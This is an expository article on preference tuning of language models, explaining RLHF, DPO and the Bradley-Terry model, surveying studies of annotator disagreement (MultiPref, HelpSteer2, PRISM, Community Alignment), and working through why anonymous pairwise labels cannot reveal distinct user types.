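# Inferring user personas for preference tuning, and the limits of pairwise preference data

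## What does a language model learn when people choose between two answers?

Preference tuning trains a language model on people's choices between answers to the same question. In the first and longest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next word of an enormous body of text. It can then continue a passage but does not reliably answer a question, so developers train it further. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides this later training into three parts. Examples of good answers teach the model to follow instructions. Choices between answers teach it style, tone and other qualities that are hard to write down as rules. A newer method rewards it for correct answers that a computer can check, such as the solution to a math problem. Developers use choices because people find it far easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one.

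A choice between two answers also doesn't record the reason for it. *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks about taking brownies to a cake sale. One answer is simple and direct, and most people choose it. The other also covers how to package the brownies, and a practical person might have good reason to prefer it. Tuning on these choices pushes the model toward answers like the first and away from answers like the second.

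### From choices to scores

Each choice enters the training data as a pairwise label, made up of the prompt, the answer the person picked (the "chosen" answer) and the other answer (the "rejected" one). Lambert points out that the chosen answer need not be correct. The person only preferred it to the alternative shown, and both may be right or both wrong.

In 2022, OpenAI published the recipe that became standard, with a model called InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors as annotators, the people who supply preference labels. Annotators ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Ranking four answers yields six pairs and ranking nine yields 36, so this part of the data has far more labels than its roughly 33,000 prompts.

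Labels alone cannot rank an answer that no annotator has seen. Developers therefore assume that every answer has a score, a single number, and that scores govern choices in a fixed way. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which puts the probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give an even chance. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The formula also runs backward, from choices to scores: if 73 of every 100 annotators choose the direct brownie answer, its score must lie 1 above that of the packaging answer.

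The predicted choice between two answers depends only on the difference between their scores. Scores of 5 and 4 predict the same choices as scores of 1 and 0, so a score is not a grade on a fixed scale. Comparisons within each prompt therefore cannot show whether the answers to one prompt are better than the answers to another.

### Training on the scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these scores in two steps. Developers first fit a reward model, usually a language model with a new last layer that outputs a number instead of a word. It takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a score. For each label, training penalizes it by

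$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

The penalty is small when the reward model already scores the chosen answer higher (0.31 if it is ahead by 1) and larger when the model scores it lower (1.31 if it is behind by 1). Most comparisons in the InstructGPT data were each judged by only one contractor, to save money. A reward model trained this way scores a brownie answer using patterns that hold across thousands of unrelated prompts, such as a general preference for a certain length or tone, rather than a hundred votes on brownies.

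In the second step the language model writes answers to a supply of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left at that, training would chase the score wherever it led, including toward odd texts that the reward model overrates because nothing like them appeared in its data. So developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and maximize

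$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the starting model. The first term is the average score of the answers that $\pi$ generates. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities differ more. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that this term keeps $\pi$ within the range of answers that the reward model scores accurately, and preserves some variety when training might otherwise collapse onto one high-scoring answer.

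The number $\beta$ sets how heavily training penalizes the model for moving away from the starting model. Suppose that the starting model is equally likely to give either brownie answer, that no other answers exist, and that the direct one scores 1 higher. The best trade-off between score and penalty then gives the direct answer 73% of the time with $\beta$ at 1, 88% with $\beta$ at 0.5, and more than 99.9% with $\beta$ at 0.1. So if annotators split 73 to 27, the trained model's answers need not split the same way, and with a small $\beta$ the model almost never gives the packaging answer.

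### The same objective without a reward model

RLHF is laborious, since developers have to train several models and keep generating new answers throughout. Rafailov and colleagues found a shortcut. The trade-off above has an exact solution: the best model takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Solving that equation for the score gives

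$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. It is a sum over every possible answer, which makes it very expensive to estimate, but it depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and in that difference $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a formula for the annotators' choices that contains nothing except probabilities a language model already assigns. Developers can fit it straight to the labels. This is direct preference optimization (DPO), and its loss for one label, with chosen answer $y_c$ and rejected answer $y_r$, is

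$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

The fraction with $y_c$ is the probability that the model in training writes the chosen answer, divided by the probability that the frozen starting model does, so a value of 2 means that the probability has doubled. Its logarithm is zero if nothing has changed, positive if the answer has become more likely and negative if it has become less likely. The fraction with $y_r$ is the same ratio for the rejected answer. Multiplying each logarithm by $\beta$ gives a score, which Rafailov and colleagues call the implicit reward, and the difference inside the brackets is an ordinary Bradley-Terry gap between the two scores. The function $\sigma$ converts this gap into the probability of the choice the annotator made, and $-\log$ converts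 that probability into a penalty that shrinks toward zero as the probability approaches 1.

When training starts, both fractions equal 1, the gap is zero and the loss is about 0.69, the same as for random guessing. Each update makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the update is larger for pairs that the implicit scores put in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues report that the language model can degenerate without this weighting. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a score gap of 1 requires the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one to grow by a factor of about 22,000. But the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its words, so over a hundred words this growth is only about 10% per word.

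The frozen model in the denominators constrains training as the RLHF penalty does, so *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the constraint as implicit. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarizing and answering single questions. DPO removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning, but it keeps the labels and the Bradley-Terry assumption, so, like RLHF, it cannot learn from information that the labels leave out.

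### One score for everyone

In all these formulas, the score depends on the prompt and the answer, but not on the person. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) call this the preference homogeneity assumption. Both RLHF and DPO assume that a single score function captures the interests of the whole population.

Shirali and colleagues note that the founding studies of such choice models described a single individual, who may waver between two options. Applied to a crowd in which 27 people in 100 want packaging advice, the formula treats the split as the wavering of one average person, who would pick the direct answer 73 times out of 100. Shirali and colleagues prove that a mixed population does not in general behave like any such person.

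Still, the assumption has some support. Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the untuned GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and Ouyang and colleagues found a similar preference among contractors who had supplied none of the training data. They also divided their training annotators into five groups, fitted reward models on four of the groups and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted 69.6% of the choices of the group they had not seen, compared with 72.4% for the groups they had. The drop would have been much larger if the annotators' tastes had little in common. People agree on a lot of what makes an answer good, such as following the instruction and not inventing facts. But these annotators had all passed the same screening and worked from the same instructions, which tends to make people agree. The test also has little bearing on the brownie case, where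 both answers are adequate and the choice between them depends on what the reader needs.

### What a label leaves out

A pairwise label omits who made the choice, for what reason, and how strongly that person felt about it.

OpenAI evidently knew which contractor had made each choice, since Ouyang and colleagues sorted the contractors into groups, but the reward model took only a prompt and an answer as input. In many settings, nobody can observe the person choosing. The label is then anonymous, meaning that nobody can link it to other labels by the same person. In anonymous data, one annotator who picked the practical answer all fifty times looks exactly like fifty annotators who each picked it once.

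Balepur and colleagues imagine a user who asks what to eat tonight and prefers "Pizza!" to "Go eat steak". The user may want vegetarian options, like enthusiasm, or just like short answers. The label is consistent with all three reasons, but each predicts different preferences on the next question.

Annotators often do report how strongly they prefer an answer. Lambert describes an eight-point scale from early work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that runs from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. The developers then reduced these ratings to a binary signal before training the reward model. The Bradley-Terry gap doesn't restore the lost information, because across a crowd it grows with the share of choices that go one way, regardless of how much each person cared. If ninety people who barely care choose the direct answer, and ten choose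 the other because the brownies won't arrive in one piece without its packaging advice, the gap is 2.2 in favor of the direct answer.

Annotators are usually not the users of the finished model. The InstructGPT contractors were mostly English-speaking people in the United States or Southeast Asia, paid to follow instructions written by OpenAI's researchers. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and the contractors had to infer what the customer wanted without seeing how the answer would be used. Ouyang and colleagues say that their method aligned the model with this group, and with the researchers who instructed it, more than with "human values" at large. According to Lambert, professional workforces still produce much of the data for the best-known models, although some products also show users two answers and ask which they like better. Language models now supply many labels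 too, in a proportion that the leading developers do not disclose, and neither they nor the paid annotators need the answer for a task of their own.

### Personas, user types and written profiles

Researchers who try to put the missing person back into the data work with several notions that are easy to mix up.

A persona is a short text that describes a user's needs, interests or traits, and the model receives it alongside the prompt. Balepur and colleagues write their personas in the form "The user is [attribute] and prefers [explanation of preference]". For the packaging answer, a persona might be "The user is practical and prefers advice that covers logistics". It only has to describe someone who would have had reason to choose that answer, not a particular person.

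A user type is a group of people who share the same scores for answers. Shirali and colleagues write the score as $r(x,y;u)$, where $u$ is the type, so the same answer $y$ to the same prompt $x$ can score higher for one group than for another. People can belong to a type without anyone knowing it, and the type may be impossible to describe in words.

A written profile describes one actual user and is based on that user's own history. If a teacher has asked about transport and storage in several earlier conversations, her profile might record that she organizes events and wants practical detail. Researchers can compare a profile with the user's later choices, but they can't do this for a persona inferred from a single anonymous label, because they don't know whose choice it was.

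## How much do people disagree about which answer is better, and why?

When only one person judges each pair of answers, as in most of the InstructGPT data, we can't tell whether another person would have made the same choice. In a few datasets, several people judged the same pair. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual judgments from two of these datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose prompts come mostly from real conversations with chatbots.

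MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each judged by four annotators, who could call a tie or say whether the answer they preferred was significantly or only slightly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five annotators scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the difference between the two scores gives the preference. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as contested if each answer had at least one annotator who preferred it, leaving out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. They found that 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were contested. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators on both sides thought the answer they preferred was significantly better.

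Developers rarely see these splits. HelpSteer2 left the pairs with high disagreement out of its published dataset, and when a pair has several judgments, the standard practice is to keep only the majority choice.

### What people split over

Zhang and colleagues read roughly 100 contested pairs from each dataset and sorted the disagreements into ten causes. A pair can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

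| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one answer describes the server and the other displays its command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 356 or 53 words on whether a gold or silver necklace makes the better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or headings for a comparison of two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
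| Taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat for someone new to the term | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether to list "acceptable" ways to physically discipline a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether to attempt a garbled arithmetic question | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the U.S. government | 5% | 4% |
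| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways to push back on a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes that some annotators missed or minded less | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste or an unclear prompt rather than annotator error. The table supports this, since errors play a part in at most a quarter of the contested pairs. But the shares are rough, because three of the researchers agreed only moderately on the causes when they labeled the same 50 pairs from each dataset. Even when one answer is seven times as long as the other, a reader can't tell whether length decided anyone's vote. Each annotator also judged a pair only once, so the data can't show whether they would have made the same choice a week later.

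### How reward models score contested pairs

If a reward model captured an even split among annotators, it would give both answers the same score. Zhang and colleagues trained several reward models on the two datasets and found that they did not do this. One model, trained on HelpSteer2's combined scores, put the two answers an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on a winner and 1.34 points apart when they strongly preferred opposite answers. The average gap fell to 0.86 when most annotators had called a tie.

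A narrow gap between the scores a model gives two answers doesn't help identify disagreement either. The Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49 at picking out strongly contested pairs, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Training them on every individual judgment instead of the majority choice made little difference.

Zhang and colleagues did better with a reward model that predicts an average and a spread for each answer instead of a single number. It reached 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and predicted annotators' choices as accurately as the Bradley-Terry models. So the text of the answers gives a weak clue to how divisive they are.

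LLM judges, language models that choose between answers in place of people, have the same problem. The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested could declare a tie, but on MultiPref it named a winner in 76% of the strongly contested pairs, compared with 73% of the pairs where annotators agreed. When annotators disagreed about whether the model should have refused, the judge picked the answer that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. A benchmark that uses such a judge would penalize a model that refuses whenever some users think it should.

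### Different people, different favorites

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it, so researchers can study who disagrees with whom. The 1,500 participants were English-speaking people born in 75 countries, including samples matched to the census in the United Kingdom and the United States. They first described their background, their values and how they wanted a language model to behave. Each then held about six conversations: two on any subject, two on something that reflected their values and two on something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The models had instructions to stay under 50 words, so that length would not decide the ratings. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations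 and 68,371 ratings.

In the opening survey, participants largely agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed about whether a model should reflect their own values, with ratings that averaged 54 and spread widely on both sides.

Model rankings also depended on who was rating and what the conversation was about. Zephyr-7b did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in open-ended ones, and Claude 2 did the reverse. Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than it did overall, while Llama-7b ranked seven places lower among those from Asia. Some of this is chance, because even random groups of 100 participants ranked the top ten models quite differently. The U.S. sample gives a steadier result. When its most popular model appeared alongside three others, it was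 the participant's first choice only 45% of the time. Chance would give 25%, so participants shared some preferences, but most preferred another model.

PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, which makes it hard to separate differences in taste from differences in subject. Kirk and colleagues therefore looked for groups of participants who had asked almost the same thing. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious participants had asked whether God exists. Preferences still varied within these groups, although participants had not all seen the same answers.

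### Answers that nobody gets to choose

Annotators can only disagree about the answers they are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model only produces secular answers, the labels won't reveal this difference, however many are collected.

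To test how often this happens, they surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The survey used 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. For most prompts, the researchers prepared answers that differed along one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One dimension runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress personal autonomy. Each participant chose among four answers to each of 20 prompts.

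In every country, most people were near the middle, but a substantial share were in each of the four corners, such as traditional with self-expression or secular with survival. Part of that spread must be noise, since each person's position is based on only about 14 choices across both dimensions. Answers from the 21 language models varied much less. In English, nearly all of them were in the secular, self-expressive corner, and they matched the preferences of only 41% of people. When a model wrote four answers to the same prompt, the set included a traditional one 15% of the time and a survival one 30% of the time.

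Zhang and colleagues then showed that this narrow range prevents a model from learning. They took PRISM's prompts and had an LLM judge label the answers as someone with, for example, traditional values would. Tuning on the original answers from 21 models hardly moved the model toward those values, even though the judge applied them consistently. They then repeated the test after asking a single model for "four responses that represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the tuned models beat the original model in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons.

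They used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators from the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Half of the annotators completed at least 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM, and at least ten people judged the same answers for 2,582 of the prompts. Researchers can therefore use the dataset to study one person's choices across many prompts and to compare different people's choices on the same prompt.

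### How far demographics predict preferences

Some preferences differ by demographic group, but a developer could infer what a person wants from a short questionnaire only if age, gender or nationality largely determined it. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (2025) reports strong statistical evidence that younger people marked toxic answers down more sharply than older people did, but no clear difference between men and women. Using PRISM's U.S. sample, Kirk and colleagues simulated letting 100 participants pick one model for everyone. Non-white participants were less satisfied when all 100 were white than when the group was representative.

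But we can infer little about any one member from an average difference between groups. Kirk and colleagues also tested whether gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region of birth predicted the topics people raised. Only 11% of the relationships were statistically significant, though chance would produce just 1%. When they clustered similar prompts, 84% of the clusters were at least as demographically mixed as random sampling would make them.

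The five-country survey also found people in every corner of the value map within each country, so nationality leaves much of the variation unexplained. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) reviews 70 works on the subject and draws the same distinction. Demographic labels help define a population and check how well a model serves it, but they don't justify assuming that a group's members share one viewpoint.

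*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly. It brought back 530 of the PRISM participants two years later to talk to several models without knowing which was which. Some talked to a model whose prompt contained only their demographic details, and rated it 52 out of 100 on average. Others talked to a model whose prompt also summarized their earlier preferences, and rated it 59. The gap suggests that a person's history contains information that demographics lack, though models with such prompts also tended to write shorter answers, which participants liked less.

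### Four sources of a split vote

Suppose 100 annotators split 73 to 27 between the direct brownie answer and the one with packaging advice. Several explanations would fit this split. Perhaps 27 annotators always want practical detail. Perhaps every annotator wavers and would choose the direct answer 73% of the time. Perhaps they all have the same tastes, but 27 thought the user was asking about transport. Or perhaps 46 want the direct answer and the other 54 have no preference and pick at random, with 27 choosing each answer, so nobody prefers the packaging advice.

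These cases call for different responses. Stable differences are a reason to give different people different answers, and an ambiguous prompt is a reason to ask the user what they meant. Wavering is a reason to collect more labels, and indifference hardly needs a response. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) makes a similar division and proves that lasting disagreement cannot be distinguished from momentary noise or a hidden tie using anonymous labels.

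There is good evidence that people have stable general preferences. Of the participants who returned for PRISM-X, 92% agreed that the instructions they had written for a language model two years earlier still reflected what they wanted. It is less clear how much these preferences determine a particular choice. In the original PRISM study, the qualities that people called important in the survey correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing an answer.

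Individual choices are much less steady. In PRISM-X, participants rated and ranked the same four models after each set of conversations, and their top-rated model was also their top-ranked one only 69% of the time. In a small retest reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of them.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked fifty people to choose between pairs of answers and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, Wu secretly showed them the answer they had rejected and described it as their choice. They didn't object in 91% of these cases, and some praised the answer they had rejected. This suggests that many of the preferences were weak, though it doesn't prove that the first choices were arbitrary, since people saw only one answer at that point and may have trusted the description.

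Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that annotators' inconsistency skews the labels in one direction, so collecting more labels would not average it out. When they removed the least consistent annotators from two sets of human ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Removing people also changes whose views count, so some of the shift may reflect real differences between careful and careless annotators.

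Measured by underspecified tasks, ambiguity accounts for about a fifth of the contested pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Some of it arises only because annotators judge other people's prompts. For example, whoever asked for a pretend database server presumably knew which kind of answer they wanted. The instructions to annotators can also be ambiguous. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third easy to act on. Their votes would then split even if each annotator were consistent.

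Annotators can record indifference when ties are allowed, as in MultiPref, but not when they have to choose. Indifference also overlaps with wavering, because people who barely prefer one answer are more likely to change their minds. In the three-day retest, people who had called an answer only slightly better kept that preference in 17 of 29 cases, which is close to chance. The researchers therefore used only the "much better" judgments to test their models.

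## Why can pairwise labels not show what different users want?

A 73 to 27 split between two answers can come from lasting differences in taste, from wavering, from an ambiguous prompt or from indifference. Collecting more labels of the same kind may not show which. Statisticians call a fact about a population identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would be enough to recover it. If two different populations produce exactly the same data, the difference between them is not identifiable, so neither more data of that kind nor a better algorithm can recover it.

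Researchers have proved several limits on what pairwise labels can show about different users' preferences. Each result depends on assumptions about how people choose and on what the dataset records about them, so the proofs also indicate which extra information would be worth collecting.

### Three populations behind an even split

Suppose a very large number of people each give one anonymous label on the two brownie answers, and they split 50/50. Saravanan and colleagues describe three populations that would vote this way. In the first, everyone wavers and is equally likely to choose either answer on any given day. In the second, half the people always choose the direct answer and half always choose the packaging advice. In the third, nobody has a preference, and people pick at random because the form requires a choice.

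As with the 73 to 27 split, these three populations call for different responses, but their labels all look like a long series of fair coin flips. Suppose a test reports "two camps" 80% of the time when there really are two camps. The labels look the same when everyone wavers, so the test will also report "two camps" 80% of the time in that case. Saravanan and colleagues prove that any test based only on anonymous labels must be wrong at least half the time for one of these two populations.

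### What a 70/30 vote leaves open

Saravanan and colleagues also work out exactly how much a vote leaves undetermined. They start from each person's lean, which is the chance that the person prefers answer A minus the chance that they prefer answer B. Someone who always prefers A has a lean of 1, someone who always prefers B has a lean of −1, and someone who wavers evenly or doesn't care has a lean of 0. Three numbers then describe the population's view of a pair:

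- $\mu$, the average lean.
- $\tau$, the variance of the lean from person to person. This measures stable disagreement. It is 0 if everyone has the same lean and 1 if half the people always prefer A and half always prefer B.
- $\alpha$, the average chance that a person has no preference.

If people without a preference pick each answer equally often, the share of votes for A is $(1+\mu)/2$. A 70/30 vote therefore means that $\mu$ is 0.4. The other two numbers can take any values in what Saravanan and colleagues call the feasible region:

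$$0 \le \alpha \le 1-|\mu|, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1-\alpha-\mu^2$$

$\alpha$ is limited because people without a preference split evenly, so they can't give either answer a lead. A 40-point lead for A requires at least 40% of people to have a preference, so $\alpha$ is at most 0.6. $\tau$ is limited because only people with a preference can have lasting disagreements. With a 70/30 vote, $\tau$ can be anything from 0 to $0.84-\alpha$. Every combination of $\alpha$ and $\tau$ in the region corresponds to a population that could have cast the vote, and the table gives five examples.

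| Population behind a 70/30 vote | $\alpha$ | $\tau$ | Two different people disagree | One person, asked twice, changes answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time | 0 | 0 | 42% | 42% |
| 70 in 100 always prefer A, 30 always prefer B | 0 | 0.84 | 42% | 0% |
| 50 always prefer A, 10 always prefer B, 40 never have a preference | 0.4 | 0.44 | 42% | 20% |
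| 40 always prefer A, 60 never have a preference | 0.6 | 0.24 | 42% | 30% |
| Everyone has no preference 60% of the time and otherwise prefers A | 0.6 | 0 | 42% | 42% |

A model that always gives answer A would fail 30 people in 100 if 70 prefer A and 30 prefer B. It would fail 10 if 50 prefer A, 10 prefer B and 40 have no preference, and nobody if 40 prefer A and the other 60 have no preference.

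All of this assumes that people without a preference choose evenly, which favors pairwise labels. Suppose that 30 people prefer B and the other 70 have no preference but click whichever answer appears first. If A is always first, it wins 70 to 30 even though nobody prefers it. Saravanan and colleagues prove that when nobody knows how indifferent people choose, pairwise labels cannot identify even the average lean. Shuffling the answers would remove this bias, but not a habit of clicking the longer one.

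### Asking twice and allowing people to abstain

A developer can measure stable disagreement by asking some people about the same pair twice. Wavering makes two different people disagree, and it makes one person disagree with their own earlier answer just as often. A stable difference in taste, however, only makes different people disagree. Subtracting one rate from the other removes the wavering, and what remains is exactly half of the stable variance:

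$$D_{\text{different people}} - D_{\text{same person}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

Suppose 70% of users choose one response and 30% choose the other. If the users form two groups with fixed preferences, two different people disagree 42% of the time, but the same person asked twice always gives the same answer. If instead every user wavers and picks the first response 70% of the time, both rates of disagreement are 42%. The gap between the two rates is 0.42 in the first case and zero in the second.

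In the small retest described earlier, people changed their choice 32% of the time. Two people drawn at random from a large population can disagree about a pair at most half the time, on average. If 32% is typical, the gap between these two rates is at most 0.18, and the formula gives an average stable variance of at most 0.36 out of a possible 1. There could still be lasting differences in taste, but much of the disagreement in such data would come from people wavering.

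Asking people twice can't distinguish wavering from indifference, because people who pick at random change their answers too. In the table, the population that wavers between A and B and the population that often has no preference both change their answers 42% of the time. An "abstain" option separates them if people use it whenever they have no preference, and the share who abstain is then $\alpha$. Abstentions alone can't separate waverers from fixed camps, because neither group would abstain. A developer therefore needs both repeated answers and abstentions to determine all three numbers.

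These remedies rest on assumptions. The formula for repeats requires a person's two answers to be independent given their lean. An annotator who remembers the first answer and repeats it to be consistent will look like a member of a fixed camp. A single abstain button also can't distinguish people who find the answers equally good from people who can't compare them, and Saravanan and colleagues show that separate buttons would. Even a correct estimate of $\tau$ doesn't prove a difference in values, because two annotators who read "helpful" differently will disagree as steadily as two who want different things.

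The estimates are also noisy for any single pair. With 16 people asked twice, the typical error in $\tau$ can be as large as 0.25. A developer could average the gap over many pairs to learn how much stable disagreement a dataset contains, but would need many more repeats to find out which pairs the disagreement comes from.

Saravanan and colleagues tested their remedies only on synthetic data. They created 360 pairs in three equal groups, each with a different correct response to disagreement, which was to treat it as noise, to personalize or to ask for more information. All three groups had the same vote splits, and with only anonymous labels, the decision rule did no better than chance. Adding repeats let it identify the pairs that called for personalization, and adding an abstain option let it identify those that called for more information. It reliably recovered all three responses only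 when it had both. The labels came from a simulation built on the theory's assumptions, with no people or language models involved, so the test confirms the algebra but doesn't show how well the remedies would work with real annotators.

### Opposite tastes cancel out

These results treat each pair of answers separately. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) prove that even when a developer has labels on thousands of pairs, the patterns across them can fail completely to reveal the camps.

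They assume that an answer's score is a weighted sum of its features. The features might be relevance, style or the amount of practical detail, and the weights are a person's tastes. With a single feature, the score is the person's taste $\beta$ multiplied by the answer's position on that feature. Now suppose that half the population has taste $\beta$ and the other half has the exact opposite, $-\beta$. If two answers differ by $d$ on the feature, the share of people who choose the first is

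$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(\beta d) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(-\beta d) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

because $\sigma(-z) = 1 - \sigma(z)$. Whatever one half of the population adds to the vote, the other half takes away. Every pair splits 50/50, whichever answers the developer picks and however strong the tastes are. A population with strong opposing tastes, one with mild opposing tastes and one with no tastes at all would produce identical data on every pair that anyone could ask about. The same holds with many features, as long as one half of the population has the opposite taste on each of them.

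The two halves don't need to be the same size for the problem to arise. If 70 people in 100 have a taste of 2 and 30 have a taste of −2, the same algebra gives

$$0.7\,\sigma(2d) + 0.3\,\sigma(-2d) = 0.4\,\sigma(2d) + 0.3$$

The right-hand side is also the vote of a population in which 40 people have a taste of 2 and 60 choose at random. In effect, the 30 people in the minority cancel out 30 from the majority, and all 60 look indifferent. Anonymous pairwise labels show only how many more people hold a taste than hold its opposite. A minority whose taste is the opposite of the majority's is therefore the hardest kind to detect, even though a single model would serve it worst.

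Exact opposites are a special case, and other mixtures can be easier to recover. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) calls a mixture of two user types, each with its own Bradley-Terry scores, generically identifiable if recovery would almost never fail for scores drawn at random. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026), such a mixture is generically identifiable when people compare every pair among at least five answers. Counting makes this plausible. Five answers form ten pairs, which give ten vote shares for nine unknowns. The unknowns are four relative scores for each type and the size of one type. Four answers give only six vote shares for seven unknowns.

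Anonymous pairwise labels can therefore sometimes reveal user types, but the positive result assumes that there are exactly two types. It also requires precise vote shares for every pair among the same five answers, whereas preference datasets usually contain only a few answers to each prompt and often one judgment per pair. Two groups with exactly opposite tastes belong to the negligible set of cases where recovery fails, and groups with nearly opposite tastes would produce votes so close to even that separating them would take an enormous amount of data.

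Anonymity also hides the average score across users. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can rank answers by this average without information about the annotators. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that RLHF with anonymous labels can reach at most one set of score parameters, however the developer selects the pairs. If the developer could weight each label according to who gave it, RLHF could reach any weighted average of the individuals' parameters.

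Response times can help recover a population's average preference from anonymous labels, since people tend to decide faster when they have a stronger preference. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) combines each anonymous choice with the time it took, and recovers the average when scores are linear. Its tests used synthetic data and a dataset of choices between rewards at different times, which are much quicker to read than two long chatbot answers. The method recovers only an average, so it can't show how many people hold each taste.

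### Why a third option helps

Chidambaram and colleagues found that the cancellation disappears if each person picks a favorite from three answers instead of two. Suppose one answer about the brownies has a full packaging plan (position 1), another has a single sentence on transport (position 0), and a third leaves logistics out (position −1). Half the users have a taste of +2 for practical detail, so they score the answers 2, 0 and −2. The other half have a taste of −2, so they score them −2, 0 and 2.

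With more than two options, the Bradley-Terry rule becomes that the chance of choosing an answer is proportional to $e$ raised to its score. For both groups, the chance of choosing the middle answer is

$$\frac{e^{0}}{e^{2}+e^{0}+e^{-2}} = \frac{1}{7.39+1+0.14} \approx 11.7\%$$

If everyone were indifferent, each of the three answers would get 33.3% of the vote. The groups' opposite tastes cancel out in a choice between two answers, but in a choice among three, both groups avoid the middle answer, which lowers its share. That share also depends on how strong the tastes are. With tastes of +1 and −1, it would be 24.5%, although every pairwise vote would still be 50/50.

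The middle answer gets a low share of the vote even though it ties with each of the other two in pairs. If it were a bad answer, it would lose those pairs as well. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, a single set of scores can't produce both results, because ties in every pair would mean equal scores, and equal scores would give each answer a third of the vote.

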